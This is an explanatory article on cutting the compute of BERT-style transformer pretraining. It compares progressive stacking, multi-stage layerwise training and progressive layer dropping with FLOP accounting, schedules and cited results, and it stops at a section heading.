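# Progressive layer dropping and gradual stacking: cutting the compute of transformer pretraining, and how the two compare at equal FLOPs

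## What a layer costs, and what it means to save compute

Progressive layer dropping and gradual stacking both reduce the computation needed to pretrain a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer is a stack of layers that share one design and differ only in their weights. Ordinary training runs every layer on every batch of text. Layer dropping keeps the whole stack but skips a random selection of layers at each training step. Stacking starts with a short stack and adds layers in stages, initializing the new layers with weights copied from existing ones.

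Researchers developed both methods mainly on BERT, a language model from Google, and since 2023 they have disagreed about how much compute the methods save. It is easy to skip a quarter of the work, but hard to produce a better model than ordinary training would with a quarter less compute.

### BERT, its training task and its scores

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a model in two sizes, BERT-Base with 12 layers and BERT-Large with 24. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token by a vector of d numbers (768 in Base, 1,024 in Large). During pretraining, a program picks 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and the model predicts the originals from the text on both sides. The original recipe also trained the model to judge whether one passage really followed another, a task that later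 recipes often leave out. Pretraining ran for a million steps of 256 sequences each, with sequences of 128 tokens for the first 90% of the steps and 512 for the rest. Fine-tuning then trains the model a little further on labelled examples for a particular job.

The comparisons use two kinds of score. One is validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts hidden tokens in text held back from training. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. A loss of 1.72 means that the correct token typically received a probability of about 0.18, and lowering the loss by 0.02 raises that probability by 2%. Several of the disputes depend on gaps of about that size. For comparison, Izsak, Berchansky and Levy (2021), in *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget*, trained models of BERT-Large's size for 24 hours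 under many hyperparameter settings, and the five best settings finished with losses between 1.717 and 1.723. Losses from different studies are not directly comparable, since they depend on the text and on how it is split into tokens.

The other score comes from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English tasks on which researchers fine-tune the pretrained model. In MNLI, the model decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Devlin and colleagues reported an average of 79.6 for BERT-Base and 82.1 for BERT-Large, a gain of 2.5 points for three times the parameters. The average also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Izsak and colleagues list BERT-Base at 81.5, but they fine-tuned on MNLI first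 for three of the smaller tasks, one of which has only 2,500 training examples. A lead of a few tenths of a point on GLUE is therefore weak evidence unless the fine-tuning recipe is the same and the result holds over several runs.

### Inside a layer

Each layer has two sub-layers. The attention sub-layer mixes information between tokens by updating each token's vector with a weighted average over the vectors of the whole sequence. The feed-forward sub-layer then processes each token separately, multiplying its vector by one matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix. A residual connection adds each sub-layer's input to its output. The layer also uses layer normalisation (LN), which shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset.

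Where the normalisation sits turns out to matter a good deal. The original BERT is post-LN, with the normalisation after the addition:

h = LN(x + Attention(x)), then y = LN(h + FeedForward(h))

The pre-LN variant normalises only what goes into each sub-layer and leaves the residual path alone:

h = x + Attention(LN(x)), then y = h + FeedForward(LN(h))

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed why post-LN models are sensitive to the learning rate. At the start of training, the expected gradients near the output layer are large, so a high learning rate makes training unstable. Practitioners therefore have to use warm-up, raising the rate slowly from almost zero. In one German-to-English translation test, a post-LN model had a BLEU score, the standard measure of translation quality, of 8.45 without warm-up and around 34 with it. Pre-LN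 gradients are well behaved from the start, and the paper's pre-LN models reached comparable quality without warm-up.

The residual connection is what makes both families of methods possible. In a pre-LN model, write x₀ for a token's vector at the bottom of the stack and fᵢ for everything that layer i adds. After L layers the vector is

x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + f_L(x_{L−1})

Skipping a layer deletes one term from this sum. The layers above still receive a vector of the right length, and it is not very different from usual. A skipped layer is the identity for that step, so it needs no forward pass, backward pass or weight update, as Zhang and He (2020) point out in *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*. Adding a layer adds a term to the sum. The new layer can go anywhere, since every layer's inputs and outputs are vectors of length d.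 If its term is small, the enlarged model computes nearly what the smaller one did.

*Efficient Stagewise Pretraining via Progressive Subnetworks* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) analyses how much removing one layer changes the loss in a simplified case, a deep network of L purely linear layers with random weights. With both residual connections and normalisation, each layer adds a vector of about the same length in a more or less unrelated direction. The length of the sum grows like √L, and the loss gap between the full network and one missing a random layer shrinks at least as fast as 1/√L. Without the residual connections, the gap need not shrink as the network gets deeper. The same is true if the network keeps the residual connections but lacks normalisation, because each layer then enlarges the vector by a constant factor, and losing any one layer changes the result by a constant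 proportion.

An experiment by Zhang and He supports the same conclusion for trained transformers rather than random linear networks, and shows that the effect depends on where the normalisation is placed. They trained BERT while keeping each layer with probability 0.5. The post-LN version performed markedly worse, and its training diverged when they raised the learning rate, while the pre-LN version ended with only a slightly worse validation loss. The formulas suggest that this happens because post-LN normalises the running sum itself, so every layer rescales everything below it and no path from bottom to top is left untouched.

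### Counting the operations

Nearly all of a layer's arithmetic is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. The attention sub-layer has four matrices of size d × d, and the feed-forward sub-layer has two of size d × 4d. Together they hold 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights, and biases and normalisation add too little to matter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the same count for a standard transformer.

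In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That is 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per weight, or 24d² per token for the layer. The backward pass computes how the loss changes with each weight and how it changes with each input, which carries the error signal to the layer below. Each of these computations is a matrix product as large as the forward one, so the backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass. The total is 6 FLOPs per weight per token, or 72d² per token for the layer.

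One piece of work involves no weights and needs its own term. Attention compares every token with all S tokens of the sequence and then averages over them. The derivation in *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, puts this at 12Sd FLOPs per token and layer, forward and backward together, when every token attends to every other, as in BERT. Models that read only leftwards need half as much. So:

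training cost of one layer, per token ≈ 72d² + 12Sd

For BERT-Base, a layer has 7.08 million weights, and the first term is 42.5 million FLOPs. The second term is 1.2 million FLOPs at a sequence length of 128 and 4.7 million at 512, or 3% and 10% of the layer's compute. This is in line with the remark in *Token Dropping for Efficient BERT Pretraining* (2022) that attention operations typically take less than a tenth of the compute. The split hardly matters for layer dropping and stacking, because both terms disappear when a layer does not run. The optimiser's arithmetic is also negligible, since it updates each weight once per step, while the passes above use each weight at least once for each of the 32,768 tokens in a batch of short sequences.

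The output layer takes the same amount of compute no matter how many transformer layers are missing. To predict a hidden token, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column for every entry in its vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, according to *On the validity of pre-trained transformers for natural language processing* (2021), so this matrix has 23.4 million weights, as many as 3.3 layers. Training it takes 141 million FLOPs for each token it processes, compared with 524 million for all 12 layers at a sequence length of 128.

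BERT predicts only the 15% of tokens selected for prediction, so the output layer needs to process only those. It uses 21 million FLOPs per input token, or 4% of BERT-Base's training compute, compared with 21% if it processed every token. The table shows the compute for a training step at different depths relative to the full 12 layers, calculated with the formulas above at a sequence length of 128.

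| Layers run | Counting layers only | Output layer on masked tokens | Output layer on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 28% | 41% |
| 6 | 50% | 52% | 61% |
| 9 | 75% | 76% | 80% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Counting layers gives a good estimate of compute in the third column but a poor one in the last, where a 3-layer model needs well over 1.5 times the compute its depth suggests. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* deliberately leaves the vocabulary matrices out of its estimates, which does little harm for large models, but *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that this biases estimates for small ones. The bias is relevant to stacking because the model is small in the early stages of a run.

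Common BERT software computes predictions only at the masked positions. The masked-word head documented by Keras, a deep-learning library, gathers the vectors at those positions before computing predictions, and a copy of the TensorFlow BERT code hosted by Code Climate has the same step, with a comment that it is there for performance. Izsak and colleagues found that this saved 3.9% of training time in their BERT-Large set-up. The formulas would give a saving of nearly 8% of FLOPs, which suggests that a cut in FLOPs does not always shorten training by the same proportion.

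Published FLOP totals also don't always follow the same counting rules. *ELECTRA* (2020), which introduced a rival pretraining task, reports 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for training BERT-Base. The formulas here, with Devlin and colleagues' mix of short and long sequences, give 2.4 × 10¹⁹. *ELECTRA* counts the backward pass as equal to the forward pass, which lowers the total, but it also counts looking up a token's initial vector as a full matrix multiplication, which raises it. Applying those two rules and using 512-token sequences throughout gives 6.4 × 10¹⁹. Ratios are much safer than totals, since most such choices cancel when one study applies them to all its runs.

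### Average depth and relative FLOPs

A run's compute is usually estimated from its average depth, the mean number of layers run per training step. Dividing average depth by full depth gives the run's approximate FLOPs relative to the baseline, which is ordinary training of the full-depth model from random weights for the same number of steps. With random skipping, a layer that runs with probability 0.75 counts as three quarters of a layer.

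A BERT-Base run with the stage schedule 6-9-12 trains 6 layers at first, then 9, then 12. If it lasts 675,000 steps in three equal stages of 225,000, the average depth is (6 + 9 + 12) / 3 = 9. The run therefore uses 9/12 = 75% of the baseline's compute, and the baseline uses 12/9 = 1.33 times as much as the run. Papers use both forms, and "1.33×" means a saving of a quarter, though it is easy to misread as a third.

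Different schedules can use the same amount of compute. A 6-8-10-12 schedule with equal stages also averages 9 layers, and Zhang and He's progressive layer dropping averages very nearly 9. The same sequence of depths can also use different amounts of compute, depending on how long each stage lasts. Panigrahi and colleagues give the example of a 24-layer model trained on the schedule 12-16-20-24. With equal stages, it averages 18 layers and uses 75% of the baseline's compute. If the stages instead last 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 160,000 steps, the average rises to 20 layers and the run uses 83%.

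Using fewer layers reduces training time somewhat less than it reduces FLOPs. On their hardware, Panigrahi and colleagues trained BERT-Base at 10.2 steps per second with all 12 layers and at 17.9 with 6, so half the layers took 57% of the time. Their four measured speeds fit a step time of roughly 7 milliseconds per layer plus a fixed 14 milliseconds, about the time two layers take. For a schedule of 6, 8, 10 and then 12 layers in equal stages, they calculated 79% of the baseline's time, compared with 75% from the layer count alone. The gap was smaller for a 24-layer model with 1.6 billion parameters, at 84% compared with 83%.

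### Equal steps or equal FLOPs

There are two ways to compare methods that use different amounts of compute per step. In an equal-step comparison, both methods train for the same number of steps. The 6-9-12 run and the baseline each train for 675,000 steps on the same amount of text, but the staged run uses 25% less compute, so it is more efficient if it reaches the same final loss.

An equal-FLOP comparison gives both methods the same total compute and tests which produces the better model. The experimenter can cut the baseline to 506,000 steps, which matches the compute of the 6-9-12 run, or extend the staged run to 900,000 steps. Either way, the method that uses less compute per step takes more steps and trains on more text.

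Comparisons at equal steps and at equal FLOPs can disagree, because ordinary training can also save compute by stopping sooner. Returns diminish late in a run. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT-Base gained almost one point of MNLI accuracy between step 500,000 and step 1,000,000, so half of the compute went to that one point. When gains are this small, a method that skips layers could match the baseline at equal steps, or fall slightly short of it, and still be no better than a shorter ordinary run. An equal-step result shows that skipping the work did little harm, but only an equal-FLOP result can show that skipping layers is a better way to save compute than skipping steps.

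In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) argue for giving every method the same compute budget. They prefer to measure it in hours on a fixed reference machine rather than in FLOPs, because a FLOP count ignores memory access and communication between chips. Whatever the unit, the shorter baseline has to be a run planned for that length, with a learning rate that falls to its final value as the budget ends, rather than a longer run stopped early.

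## 2019: doubling a shallow BERT by copying it

*Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2019) introduced progressive stacking, which doubles the model's depth at each stage, and compared it with ordinary training over the same number of steps. Stacking cut BERT-Base's training time from 441 hours to 338, with similar final quality.

### Similar attention at different depths

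The idea came from plots of attention weights. Each attention sub-layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes how much weight every token gives to every other token. Gong and colleagues trained a 12-layer BERT and plotted these weights for a random held-out sentence. Most heads divided the weight between neighbouring tokens and the special token that opens every input. Many heads in layers 8, 10 and 12 had patterns very similar to those of heads in layers 2, 4 and 6.

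Gong and colleagues concluded that upper and lower layers have partly the same function, so weights trained for a lower layer might be a good starting point for an upper one. They also cited the success of the Universal Transformer, a model that uses the same weights at every depth.

This evidence is rather weak. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who extended the method in *Progressively Stacking 2.0*, made similar plots and found that some pairs of upper and lower layers matched but others looked very different. Two heads can also produce similar patterns from different weights, because the pattern depends on the vectors that reach each head. The more important test is whether copied layers train faster.

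### The doubling rule

Progressive stacking turns a partly trained model with L layers into one with 2L layers by copying the weights of each trained layer i into layers i and i + L of the new model. The two copies start out identical, but further training changes each one separately.

The full algorithm repeats this step k times. It starts with N/2ᵏ randomly initialized layers, trains them for a while, doubles the stack, and continues alternating training and doubling until the model has N layers. For BERT-Base with two doublings, the first model has 3 layers, A, B and C. The first doubling gives A B C A B C. Training then makes the copies' weights differ, and the second doubling puts a copy of all six layers on top of them, for a total of 12.

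Doubling changes what the model computes. Layer L + 1 has weights trained to process vectors at the bottom of the stack, but it now receives the output of layer L. Predictions therefore get worse at the switch, and the model needs further training to recover. Gong and colleagues found that the attention patterns in the new upper layers still resembled the originals just after copying. After another 70,000 steps, some heads had regained functions that the switch disrupted, and others had developed new patterns.

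### The BERT-Base experiment

Both runs trained for 400,000 steps on the same four GPUs, with 122,880 tokens per step. The data was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.4 billion words. The table lists the stages of the stacked run, with compute counted in layer-steps (one layer run for one training step).

| Stage | Layers | Steps | Layer-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 50,000 | 0.15 million |
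| Second | 6 | 70,000 | 0.42 million |
| Third | 12 | 280,000 | 3.36 million |
| Stacked run, total | – | 400,000 | 3.93 million |
| Baseline | 12 | 400,000 | 4.80 million |

At each switch, Gong and colleagues reset the state of the optimiser, Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. They left the learning rate unchanged. *UpLoop* (2026), which also begins by doubling a shallow stack, instead copies Adam's averages along with the weights.

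The stacked run reached about the same validation loss as the baseline in 23% less time, which Gong and colleagues round to "about 25%". By layer count, it saved only 18%. If time were proportional to the number of layers, the stacked run would have taken 361 hours, and any fixed time per step would have made it longer. Gong and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to the small models needing less compute and do not explain the other 23 hours saved. The 18% is therefore the safer figure for comparing this schedule with other methods.

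On the GLUE test set, the stacked model scored 78.4 and the baseline 77.4. (The same table lists the original BERT-Base at 78.3, lower than the 79.6 Devlin and colleagues reported, because the table's average is calculated differently.) Nearly nine tenths of the one-point lead comes from four tasks that each have fewer than 10,000 training examples. The largest gain, from 52.8 to 56.2, was on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. The models were nearly level on the two largest inference tasks, where stacking gained about a quarter of a point on MNLI and lost 0.3 on QNLI. Gong and colleagues found that scores on small tasks vary a lot with the random seed. The results support the claim that stacking did no harm, but are weak evidence that it produced a better model.

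They also fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining, three times each on larger tasks and six times on smaller ones. On most of the six tasks they plotted, the stacked model reached a high score after less pretraining time. They had chosen the fine-tuning settings using the baseline, so any resulting bias should favour it.

In 338 hours, the baseline would have completed about 307,000 of its 400,000 steps. The experiment did not include a baseline scheduled to finish in that time, and Kaddour and colleagues later objected that such comparisons measure ordinary training before its learning rate has fully decayed.

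### New layers that start as the identity

The earlier *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) avoids the disruption at the switch through function-preserving growth, which chooses the larger network's weights so that it gives the same output as the smaller one for every input. It widens a layer by duplicating some of the units and dividing their outgoing weights by the number of copies. It deepens the network by inserting a layer whose weight matrix is the identity matrix. The new layer passes its input on unchanged if applying the nonlinear function twice has the same effect as applying it once, as with the commonly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

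The larger network then performs as well as the smaller one from the start, and all its weights can train immediately. Chen and colleagues tested the method on Inception, a convolutional network for classifying images, and the deepened network reached good accuracy much faster than the same network trained from random weights. They wanted to speed up the training of a new model when a trained smaller one already exists, whereas the 338 hours for progressive stacking include training the small models.

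Gong and colleagues tried the same principle on BERT in two control runs. At each switch, they copied the trained weights into the lower half of the enlarged model, as in stacking. In each new upper layer, they set the last matrix of both the attention and feed-forward sub-layers to zero and initialized the other weights randomly. In the pre-LN formulas, both added terms are then zero and y = x, so the deeper model computes exactly what the shallow one did. The second run also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the zeroed matrices. Chen and colleagues had suggested that a little noise could help a new layer start to differ from the identity sooner.

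Both controls learned slowly. Their validation loss stayed well above that of the stacked model, and neither saved any training time. Plots showed that the heads in the controls' new layers had not learned the stacked model's attention patterns.

Part of the reason is how gradients reach the new weights. A sub-layer contributes W·g(x), where W is its last matrix and g(x) is everything computed before it. When W is zero, it still receives a gradient, because changing it would change the output. The weights inside g receive none, because their gradient is multiplied by W. The first step can therefore train only W, and only to use whatever g happens to produce. In the controls, g was a random attention pattern or random feed-forward features.

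Later studies describe the same problem. In *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, Bu (2025) compared several ways of adding layers to language models and found that starting them at zero preserves the model's function but makes the new layers hard to train. In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, Lok (2026) set the output matrices of new layers to zero and found that the layers became active only as those matrices trained.

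But blocked gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because the control with noise in W was also slow, and that noise lets gradients through from the first step. Gong and colleagues blame the poor starting point of the upper attention layers. Their controls also preserve the model's function and fill most of each new layer with random weights, while stacking does neither. So the experiment shows that copied layers beat mostly random ones, but not that preserving the function is itself harmful. Lok's new layers combined copying with preserving the function. Their weights were cloned from trained layers, except for the output matrices, which were set to zero.

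### When to double

Doubling later saves more compute per step, but a shallow model eventually stops improving much. To find out how long the shallow stage should last, Gong and colleagues trained a 3-layer BERT for 100,000 steps and saved a copy every 10,000. They doubled each copy to 6 layers, trained it for another 10,000 steps and compared its loss with that of a 6-layer model trained from random weights. They then repeated the experiment for doubling from 6 layers to 12.

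In both cases they found a threshold in training. Doubling the model before this point made it learn faster than a model trained at the larger depth throughout, but doubling it later gave no significant speedup. A deeper model reaches a lower loss than a shallow one when both train to convergence, so at some point further training of the shallow model is a poor use of time. The threshold came later for the step to 12 layers than for the step to 6, and Gong and colleagues inferred that deeper models benefit more from stacking. Two depths are weak evidence for a trend, and the test covered only the 10,000 steps after each switch, so it didn't measure the loss at the end of a full run.

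The learning rate schedule also affects how late a model can grow. Bu grew GPT-2 models at different points in training and checked whether they caught up with a full-depth run. When the learning rate declined along a cosine curve, models grown at about the halfway point or later did not catch up. When the rate stayed constant for most of the run and fell only near the end, models could grow as late as about 80% of the way through and still catch up. Those runs started with no transformer layers and gave the new ones random weights, so the exact percentages may not apply to progressive stacking, but its new layers should also need time at a high learning rate to adapt.

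This limits how much progressive stacking can save. In the BERT-Base run, 70% of the steps used all 12 layers, so the saving would have been only 30% even if the two earlier stages had required no compute.

### Training only the new layers

*Progressively Stacking 2.0* tries to reduce the compute used in the later stages. Yang and colleagues compared the lower six layers of a stacked BERT-Base before and after the final stage and found that their attention patterns had hardly changed. They concluded that the lower layers finish most of their learning early and that updating them for the rest of the run wastes compute.

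Multi-stage layerwise training (MSLT) adds a quarter of the final depth at each stage. The new layers start as copies of the current top layers. Only the new layers and the output layer are then trained, while the layers below stay fixed. Because BERT uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to predict them, that matrix also stays fixed after the first stage. Once the model reaches full depth, a final stage trains all its weights together. Later work on gradual stacking also adds a few copied layers per stage but usually trains the whole model throughout.

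Freezing the lower layers removes their backward pass, but the new layers still need their forward pass for input. For BERT-Base, the four growth stages and the joint stage each lasted 200,000 steps. The compute per step is as follows, counting only the layers and assuming a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass.

| Stage | Layers run forwards | Layers trained | Compute relative to a full 12-layer step |
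|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 25% |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| Third | 9 | 3 | 42% |
| Fourth | 12 | 3 | 50% |
| Joint | 12 | 12 | 100% |

Over the whole run, MSLT uses an average of 50% of the baseline's compute per step, with 40% of the backward computation and 70% of the forward computation. In the fourth stage, forward passes make up two thirds of each step's compute.

Yang and colleagues trained on 32 GPUs, which had to exchange gradients after every step. Including that communication, the backward pass took almost six times as long as the forward pass, so freezing layers cut training time by an even larger percentage than compute. At a ratio of six, the predicted time saving from the layer count is 56%, close to the 53% they measured for BERT-Base and 55% for BERT-Large. The scores below are averages over four GLUE tasks and two question-answering tests.

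| Method | BERT-Base, hours | BERT-Base, score | BERT-Large, hours | BERT-Large, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85 | 86.7 | 188 | 88.9 |
| Progressive stacking | 63 | 86.9 | 136 | 89.2 |
| MSLT | 40 | 86.8 | 84 | 88.8 |

MSLT scored slightly below the baseline on the GLUE test set, with 79.5 against 79.8 for BERT-Base and 81.3 against 81.5 for BERT-Large. Without the joint stage, BERT-Large's average on five GLUE tasks fell from 90.9 to 88.5. That stage took a fifth of the steps but more than a third of the training time, 30 of the 84 hours.

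Yang and colleagues also compared the methods at equal training time, which Gong and colleagues had not done. With about 41 hours of training for each BERT-Base model, MSLT averaged 86.3 on six GLUE tasks and ordinary training 85.4. For BERT-Large, with 42 hours each, the scores were 86.8 and 85.4. These gaps are larger than those at equal steps. But Yang and colleagues do not say whether the learning rate in the shorter baseline runs had reached its final value by the end, and the result depends heavily on that.

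### Other groups' results

*bert2BERT* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reran progressive stacking and MSLT on BERT-Base to compare them with its own growth method. Progressive stacking saved 24.3% of the baseline's FLOPs, while MSLT saved 10.7%. These figures appear to count compute until a run matches the baseline's loss, which would explain how stacking could save more than the 18% implied by its schedule.

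MSLT did worse largely because it needed a longer joint stage. After 8 passes through the data in that stage, its loss was 1.511, compared with the baseline's 1.437. That difference of 0.074 is several times larger than the gaps in most of these comparisons, and MSLT took 20 passes to close it. The optimiser and sequence lengths also differed from those in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so the rerun does not refute their result, but it suggests that the large saving depends on their set-up.

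Estimates of the savings from progressive stacking vary widely. *Reusing Pretrained Models by Multi-linear Operators for Efficient Training* (2023) reports that it saves 29.5% of FLOPs on BERT. *A Multi-Level Framework for Accelerating Training Transformer Models* (2024) reports savings of 9.5% of FLOPs and 8.4% of training time on a GPT model. For image classifiers, the first paper reports the smaller saving, 12.6% compared with 23.8% in the second.

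## 2020: progressive layer dropping

Progressive layer dropping (PLD) saves compute by skipping a random few layers at each training step. Unlike in stacking, the model has all its layers from the first step. Zhang and He at Microsoft reported that training the 12-layer BERT-Base this way took 24% less time for the same number of steps and reached the baseline's GLUE score 2.5 times sooner. The 24% saving follows from the number of layers skipped, but the 2.5-times speedup also depends on a change in the layer design and a tenfold increase in the learning rate.

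### Earlier methods with different aims

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, introduced random layer skipping for residual networks, which are image classifiers with residual connections. Very deep networks trained slowly, and gradients tended to shrink on the way down to the lowest layers, so they wanted a network that was short during training but deep in use. They gave each block of layers a keep probability, the chance that it would run at a given training step. This probability fell linearly from nearly 1 at the bottom to 0.5 at the top, because later blocks depend on the features that earlier ones extract. After training, every block runs, with its output multiplied by its keep probability.

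A network with 54 blocks ran about 40 of them per training step. On CIFAR-10, training time fell from 20.7 hours to 15.1 and the error rate from 6.41% to 5.25%. Huang and colleagues explain the lower error partly as regularisation. A network that often skips some of its blocks during training resembles an average of many shorter networks, and it overfits less.

The advantage disappeared on ImageNet, a much larger set of images. After 90 passes through the data, the error was 23.38% with skipping and 23.06% without. Huang and colleagues used the saved time for another 30 passes, which lowered the error to 21.98%, better than the baseline in about the same total time. But they also made an extra cut to the learning rate at pass 90, which the 90-pass baseline never had. When they continued the baseline for 30 more passes, its error fell to 21.78%. So the gain at equal time may have come from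 the learning rate schedule rather than from skipping blocks.

*Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) used random layer skipping in transformers for a different purpose, to train one large model that users could later cut to any depth. Its method, LayerDrop, skips each layer with the same probability, usually 0.2, so that the model learns to work with layers missing. Removing every other layer after training works about as well as searching for the best ones to remove. A 12-layer model cut to 6 layers scored 82.9 on MNLI after fine-tuning, compared with 82.3 for a 6-layer model trained from random weights.

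Fan and colleagues treated faster training as a side benefit, although skipping half the layers of a 16-layer model almost doubled its training speed. One of their results suggests a saving in compute. They trained a 48-layer model for 300,000 steps while skipping half its layers, so an average of 24 ran per step. It scored 90.4 on MNLI, compared with 90.2 for an ordinary 24-layer model trained for 500,000 steps. By layer count, the deeper model used 60% as much compute to train. However, it takes twice as much compute to run once trained, and there was no 24-layer model scheduled for 300,000 steps to compare it with.

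### Why skipping layers disrupted BERT

Randomly skipping layers worked badly in post-LN BERT, and adjusting the warm-up did not reliably stop training from diverging at higher learning rates. To find the cause, Zhang and He examined the gradients and how much each layer changes its input.

In post-LN models of 12, 24 and 48 layers, the gradients were unbalanced and shrank towards the bottom of the stack. In pre-LN models they were almost the same size at every layer. The pre-LN sum explains the difference. If x_l is the vector leaving layer l, the final vector x_L is x_l plus everything that the layers above add. For a loss E, the chain rule gives

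∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂x_l [f_{l+1}(x_l) + … + f_L(x_{L−1})])

The 1 carries the error signal directly from the top of the stack to layer l, regardless of what the layers in between compute or whether they run. Post-LN has no such term because it normalises the sum after every addition.

Zhang and He also measured the distance and the angle between each layer's input and output. After 300 steps, the upper layers changed their input a lot in both designs. Later in training, the upper layers changed it very little in the pre-LN model but still changed it a lot in the post-LN model. They interpret the pre-LN pattern as refinement, in which successive layers make small corrections to the same estimate. Skipping one correction makes the estimate less accurate, but the layers above can still use it.

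The dropping schedule is based on these measurements. Skipping layers is risky at the start of training, when every layer still changes its input heavily. Later, the upper layers are safer to skip than the lower ones, which continue to compute new features.

But post-LN models do not always fail when layers are missing. The transformer that Fan and colleagues describe is post-LN, and they trained it successfully with LayerDrop. Their translation model with a 12-layer encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) diverged in ordinary training but trained well with LayerDrop. Their BERT-style models used larger batches than Zhang and He's and a much longer warm-up, at least 24,000 steps compared with 4,000. Zhang and He therefore showed that post-LN BERT was fragile under their training recipe, which may be part of the cause.

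### The switchable block

Zhang and He's solution, the switchable transformer block, is a pre-LN layer with a random gate:

h = x + (G/p) · Attention(LN(x)), then y = h + (G/p) · FeedForward(LN(h))

Here p is the layer's keep probability. The gate G is a Bernoulli variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The program draws G once per layer at each training step and uses the same value for both sub-layers. When G is 0, both added terms vanish and y = x, so the program can skip the layer.

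When G is 1, the layer's contributions are divided by p to make up for the steps on which it is absent. A layer with p = 0.5 contributes twice its normal amount half of the time, so its average contribution is unchanged:

p · (f/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = f

Fine-tuning drops the gates and the division and starts from an ordinary 12-layer pre-LN model. Stochastic depth corrects for the same effect after training, by multiplying each block's output by p. Neither correction is exact for the whole network, because the layers above are nonlinear and so the full model's output is not the average output of all the shortened ones.

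The division also adds noise. For a fixed input, the variance of a layer's contribution is f²(1/p − 1), which equals f² at p = 0.5 and 2.3f² at p = 0.3. This may partly explain why Zhang and He saw training diverge when the keep probability fell too low, for example to 0.3. They recommend a lower limit between 0.5 and 0.9.

Neither part of the block was new. The meta-review of Zhang and He's paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference describes the method as a combination of pre-LN and stochastic layer dropping, and says its value lies in the practical training recipe. *Stochastic Depth (Block-Wise)*, from the documentation of MosaicML's training library, treats progressive layer dropping as another name for stochastic depth. It credits Zhang and He only with the gradual increase in dropping at the start of training.

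### The schedule

The schedule has one part for time and one for depth. The time part sets an overall keep level θ(t), which starts at 1 and falls towards a limit θ̄:

θ(t) = (1 − θ̄) · exp(−γt) + θ̄, with γ = 100/T

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. The depth part turns this level into a keep probability for layer i, counted from the bottom of a stack of L layers:

pᵢ(t) = 1 − (i/L) · (1 − θ(t))

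With L = 12 and θ̄ = 0.5, the top layer eventually runs on half of the steps and the bottom layer on 23 out of 24. The probability of running a layer falls linearly from bottom to top, as in stochastic depth. The table applies the two formulas to a run of 200,000 steps, the length Zhang and He used.

| Step | Share of the run | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Expected number of layers run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
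| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10.7 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 9.9 |
| 4,000 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 8.8 |
| 200,000 | 100% | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 8.8 |

The method makes more than 99% of its planned increase in dropping in the first 5% of the run. The share of the increase remaining at step t is exp(−100t/T). Most of the increase (86%) happens in the first 4,000 steps, while the learning rate is still warming up. The configuration that Microsoft released sets γ to 0.001, which makes the transition twice as fast for a run of this length.

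For the other 95% of the run, the dropping rate is practically constant, and the model doesn't return to full depth before fine-tuning. All 12 layers run together only by chance, on about 2% of steps. Panigrahi and colleagues argued in 2024 that dropping should instead decrease as training proceeds.

The expected depth follows from adding up the keep probabilities. Once θ(t) has reached 0.5, the sum is

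12 − 0.5 × (1 + 2 + … + 12)/12 = 12 − 3.25 = 8.75

or (3L − 1)/4 for any L, the formula that Huang and colleagues had derived for stochastic depth. The algorithm printed in Zhang and He's paper differs slightly from this. It starts with p = 1 for the bottom layer and lowers p only after each layer, which is equivalent to numbering the layers from 0 to 11. The bottom layer then always runs, and the expected depth is 9.25. Zhang and He give the figure as about 9, which saves 25% of the FLOPs. The two versions would save 27% and 23%, and the early steps at greater depth change these figures by only a fraction of a percentage point.

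The number of layers run also varies from step to step, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. When many GPUs share the work, each step lasts as long as the slowest GPU takes. If 64 GPUs each chose their own layers to skip, at least one would run all 12 on about two thirds of the steps, and most of the saving would be lost. MosaicML's library therefore lets all GPUs skip the same layers. According to its documentation, separate choices usually improve accuracy but slow training too much to be worthwhile in most cases.

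### The BERT-Base experiment

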